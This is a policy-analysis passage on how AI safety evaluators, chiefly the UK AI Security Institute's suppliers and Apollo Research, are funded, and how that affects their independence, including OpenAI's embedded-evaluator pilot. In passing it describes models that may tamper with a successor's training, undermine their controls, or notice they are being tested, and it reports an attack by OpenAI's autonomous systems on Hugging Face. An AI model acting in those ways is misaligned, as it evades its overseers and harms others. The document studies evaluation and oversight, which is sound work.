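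Recusal may be too weak for the most serious conflicts. In *AI safety and ARIA governance*, a September 2026 letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah said Matt Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA. She asked Narayan whether some conflicts were too significant to manage through recusal and required a change of role. ARIA's chair influences the whole funding body, so staying out of a few decisions would not remove the problem. The same is true of a small testing group run by someone with a conflict.

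### A client that needs developers' cooperation

A supplier with no ties to AI developers can still work for a client that depends on those developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's researchers were not told how the top models were trained. AISI also shared much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

Suppose a London nonprofit writes a test of whether models help users evade security checks, and AISI runs it on a model before release. The model fails badly. AISI can tell the developer privately and press for a fix, or warn the public and risk the developer cooperating less next time. It may choose to tell only the developer for good reasons, such as keeping criminals from learning about the weakness. But the nonprofit has no say in the decision. It probably never had access to the unreleased model,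 it may not learn the result, and under the usual contract terms it doesn't own the test.

The nonprofit's independence therefore protects the design of the test much better than the use of the result. AISI's suppliers were just as powerless in autumn 2026, when AISI went 17 days without access to new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

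The government has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services just as AISI changed its name. OpenAI later helped fund the Alignment Project. Staff also have personal reasons for caution, since those who expect to work for a developer one day may not want to be known for embarrassing it. The Star reported that the maximum pay at AISI, excluding senior leaders, was £145,000, while AI companies had offered some AISI staff packages worth millions.

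A 2024 House of Lords report called for stronger governance and transparency in DSIT and AISI to prevent regulatory capture, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains too much influence over the bodies meant to oversee it.

Outside evaluators who work directly with developers face a similar problem. On 30 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe, according to Byrne's transcript. Byrne did not name the evaluator. Anthropic may have had security reasons for the redactions. Burnham did not address the redactions in his answer.

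Still, AISI has some bargaining power. It gives developers free expert testing and a link to national security agencies that they could not easily buy. Burnham said that some people in the industry had asked governments to intervene. AISI has also warned publicly about the limits of current safety methods, which shows that it will say things developers may find uncomfortable, at least when it doesn't single out a company. A legal right to test models would make it easier for AISI to criticise a company by name.

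### Tests that developers would not buy

Government work can also make a safety group more independent. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented AISI as a place where researchers could look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. AISI's suppliers share some of that advantage. A developer that pays for a test can choose its subject and timing, and often decides whether anyone else sees the result. It has little reason to pay for a study that might show that its safeguards are worse than a rival's.

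AISI has paid for several kinds of work that a single developer would probably not commission. CLTR's observatory records failures in many companies' products, including Google's. Prolific's contract supports about 20 studies of whether AI makes people better at particular tasks, and a worrying result could reflect badly on every developer. AISI can also run a test it owns on each model it receives, which makes the models easier to compare than if each company hired its own tester.

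An AISI contract can also help a group stand up to a developer. A testing group that earns £400,000 a year from each of two developers would lose half its income if one left after a dispute. With another £400,000 from AISI, it would lose a third. This only helps if AISI keeps buying from the group when the developer complains, and AISI's need for access to the developer's models gives it a reason to stop.

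Some criticism of the government can come only from people it doesn't employ. When AISI became the AI Security Institute, the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and warned of the security risks of using frontier AI in defence. Advai and Faculty would have found that much harder to say because they have defence customers.

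AISI sometimes pays for scrutiny of itself, such as SaferAI's small review of its methods. But neither AISI nor the developers would want a thorough outside study of whether AISI softens its findings to keep developers' cooperation. A London group would probably need a donor to fund one.

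## Other customers and funders, and the independence each allows

A London testing group that wants to rely less on AISI can seek funding from developers, donors, investors, other governments and businesses that use AI. Each pays for something different and makes the group accountable to a different party.

| Source of money | What it pays for | How long it lasts | Whom the group must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
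| AISI contract | Tests and research that AISI specifies | A few months to about two years | AISI's researchers and budget holders |
| AI developer | Tests of its own models, and joint research | Days to months | The company under test |
| Donor | Research, policy work and running costs | One grant at a time | A foundation's staff |
| Investor | Growth, usually through a product | Until the company has spent it | Shareholders who expect a return |
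| Other government | Tests or advice | Depends on foreign budgets and elections | Officials abroad |
| Business user | Software that monitors AI agents | As long as the customer renews | Many customers, none of them essential |

Apollo is the best case to follow because in 2026 it took money from investors, launched a product for businesses and placed staff inside an AI developer.

### Apollo becomes a company

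Apollo Research announced on 20 January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others. The round was oversubscribed, but the company did not say how much it raised.

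The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had paid for much of the work behind that property, so a low price would have passed charitable money to the investors. Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining money would support work that fits its mission, such as building the field of evaluations.

Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the *AI 2027* forecast. Apollo will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors would still hold only a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them unless the company's rules give mission directors a veto. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

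Investors are safer funders than customers in one respect, because they can't ask for their money back after an unwelcome finding. But a company that needs a second round of investment has to show growth, and its shareholders can sell to an AI developer, a risk that a nonprofit avoids because it has no shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the interpretability company that hired Apollo's former researchers, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

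### A product for businesses

Apollo's product, Watcher, is for companies whose programmers use AI coding agents. One part blocks or corrects an agent's unwanted actions, such as leaking a password, as they happen. The other analyses past activity to find failures.

Selling Watcher to many businesses would protect Apollo from depending on any single customer. If 40 firms each paid £10,000 a year, losing one would cost Apollo 2.5% of the £400,000 total. But the product also creates a bias that a government contract does not. Apollo sells Watcher as protection against misbehaving agents, so it gains when people worry about them, and its research can double as advertising. This gives Apollo a reason to find too much, whereas the usual worry about an evaluator that depends on developers is that it will find too little.

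Even with investors, Apollo Research has put some research ahead of work that would be easier to sell. In May 2026 it said that evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research, behind the "Science of Scheming", which studies whether future models will develop goals their makers did not intend, and whether training can remove them. Tests of today's models cannot answer those questions. However, Apollo also set up a monitoring team whose research feeds directly into Watcher, and it has not published how it divides its budget between scheming research and monitoring.

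Apollo is also becoming less British as it expands in the United States. In May it had three people in a new San Francisco office and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year, and it planned to open its Washington office in June. Losing AISI's business would probably hurt Apollo less now than in 2024, but AISI also has less influence over an organisation it helped to establish.

### Six people inside OpenAI

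Apollo Research's normal work for developers has been brief. It tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over three days, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It found less misbehaviour in Google's Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier models, but was less confident in this result because Argon so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of this kind come too late. A model could do serious damage inside the developer months before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the developer monitors every copy it runs. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with roughly an employee's access.

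Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for such evaluators on 12 September 2026. The promise followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, an American nonprofit research lab. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine four things:

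- whether training rewards such subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

This is far more access than three days with a finished model, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that it was still much less than an employee has. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

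### Who pays, and what Apollo may publish

It is unclear who pays for Apollo's six staff. OpenAI is providing tools and computing power, and according to its conflict-of-interest rules, Apollo generally charges clients the market rate, so OpenAI may well be paying a fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the nonprofit nor its staff will accept payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing, devices and desks.

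By refusing the fee, Transluce removes only one source of pressure. It still needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team and for any further access the team requests. It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three topics. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

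A stricter rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only when OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

On paper, OpenAI gives Apollo more freedom to publish than DSIT gave RAND Europe, whose contract left the final decision on publication to the government. The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, since RAND Europe was studying infrastructure operators rather than its own client. But it shows that a government customer does not necessarily allow more openness than a company. AISI could offer its suppliers the same right Apollo has to describe what they were not allowed to see or say.

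### The dispute over access

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the pilot's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to Apollo going public while talks continued.

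OpenAI's own announcement supports Apollo on one point. In the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. That is much more than access to one part of one model's training. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access could follow, and neither side has published the full agreement. Nightingale concluded that the access on offer was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

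According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Accepting them anyway was understandable for a first attempt, but it gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders before anyone knew what those outsiders would see.

Apollo was evidently willing to criticise one of its most important partners in public. Other customers and new investment probably made that easier. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says that Apollo ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025, so it could survive a dispute with one of them. But those companies share some interests, and each could conclude from such a dispute that Apollo is a troublesome evaluator.

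Funding from other sources cannot solve the access problem. If a donor paid for the whole pilot, Apollo could refuse bad terms without losing income, but OpenAI would still decide which training records Apollo's staff could see.

### Whether donors are a safer choice

Philanthropy gives a group the most freedom in its daily work. Donors don't usually own the results, and a foundation that pays for research on scheming has no model of its own to protect. GovAI, which proposed a regulator, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which criticised ministers, both rely on donors.

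However, few large donors fund groups concerned with extreme risks. A year and a half after its launch, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments.

A donor who committed that much would have been more important to Apollo than AISI was. Even $1 million a year is about five times the roughly $195,000 that AISI probably paid for deception evaluations in 2024. If Apollo had received $3 million from other sources, the donor would have provided a quarter of its income and AISI about 5%.

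Swapping AISI for a foundation can replace one dominant funder with another. AISI specifies the work, whereas a foundation influences groups mostly by choosing which ones, and which topics, to support. Those choices affect the whole field because several groups may apply to the same foundation. If Coefficient Giving, one of Apollo's main early backers, lost interest in evaluations, its grantees could all need new money at the same time. London's exposure to this risk depends on Coefficient Giving's share of each group's income, which is not known for most of them.

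A group that gets half its money from a foundation and half from a government would be safer than one funded entirely by either, because the two are likely to change their minds for different reasons. Apollo has kept some of this protection as a company, since donors will continue to fund part of its governance work and research.

### Selling to Brussels and Washington

Having a second government as a customer would protect London groups from British spending cuts, which a second British ministry could not do. The EU is an obvious candidate because its AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. In the United States, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the Senate in 2026 about misaligned AI, and Apollo's Washington office will work on what scheming means for government procurement and national security.

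None of this shows that either government has bought an evaluation from Apollo. Testimony and briefings can lead to contracts, but they also serve Apollo's aim of influencing policy whether or not anyone pays. It is also unclear whether other London groups have won EU or American evaluation contracts.

Foreign customers could also place conflicting demands on a group. If the White House again asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, a London group testing one for an American agency might know about a danger that it could not report to AISI. Apollo's American corporate form may help it win work in Washington, but does not settle whose confidentiality rules come first.

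### Paying evaluators without tying them to one client

Longer core grants, which pay an organisation's general costs, would be the simplest reform. Apollo effectively asked for one when it sought recurring long-term commitments. With five years' funding, a group could turn down a poor contract or keep its team together between good ones. The main objection is that the donor would be committed even if the group's work got worse, and the group would still depend on that donor when the five years ended. A promise of 12 months' notice before any cut would give the group much of the same security with less risk to the donor.

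In a pooled fund, several contributors pay in and a separate body chooses the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a version for developers. Its grant round that included Apollo averaged about $450,000 per recipient, which is useful for a project but would not sustain a large testing group for long. No single developer can easily punish a recipient through such a fund. But contributions are voluntary, and the companies could all lose enthusiasm if the fund began to pay for tests that embarrassed them.

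The Commons business committee's proposal for an AI law and a separate regulator goes further, because a regulator with the right powers could secure access to models as well as money. Faisal reports that OpenAI objects to public oversight in the United States on the grounds that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. That argument is weaker in Britain, where AISI has been testing them since 2023. British ministers' reluctance to legislate is the bigger obstacle. A British regulator would also have to enforce its demands on companies whose models and staff are mostly in America.

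Compulsory testing could make matters worse if developers chose their own testers, because they would have a reason to hire the most lenient firm and testers would compete on leniency. Financial regulation offers a way to avoid this. The Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to examine a bank and make the bank pay.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Under its design, a developer would make specific safety claims, and outsiders would try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly. Apollo warned that this might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions. A regulator could address the last problem by making a release depend on the result.

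A levy on developers could pay for all this. If the law required six companies to pay £5 million a year each, the £30 million would equal half of AISI's planned annual budget, and no company could stop paying because it disliked a report. Developers would probably object to paying for tests that their rivals abroad avoided, and some might release models later in Britain. If one regulator collected the levy and chose every tester, London's testing groups would again depend on a single national customer, this time one with legal powers over the whole market.
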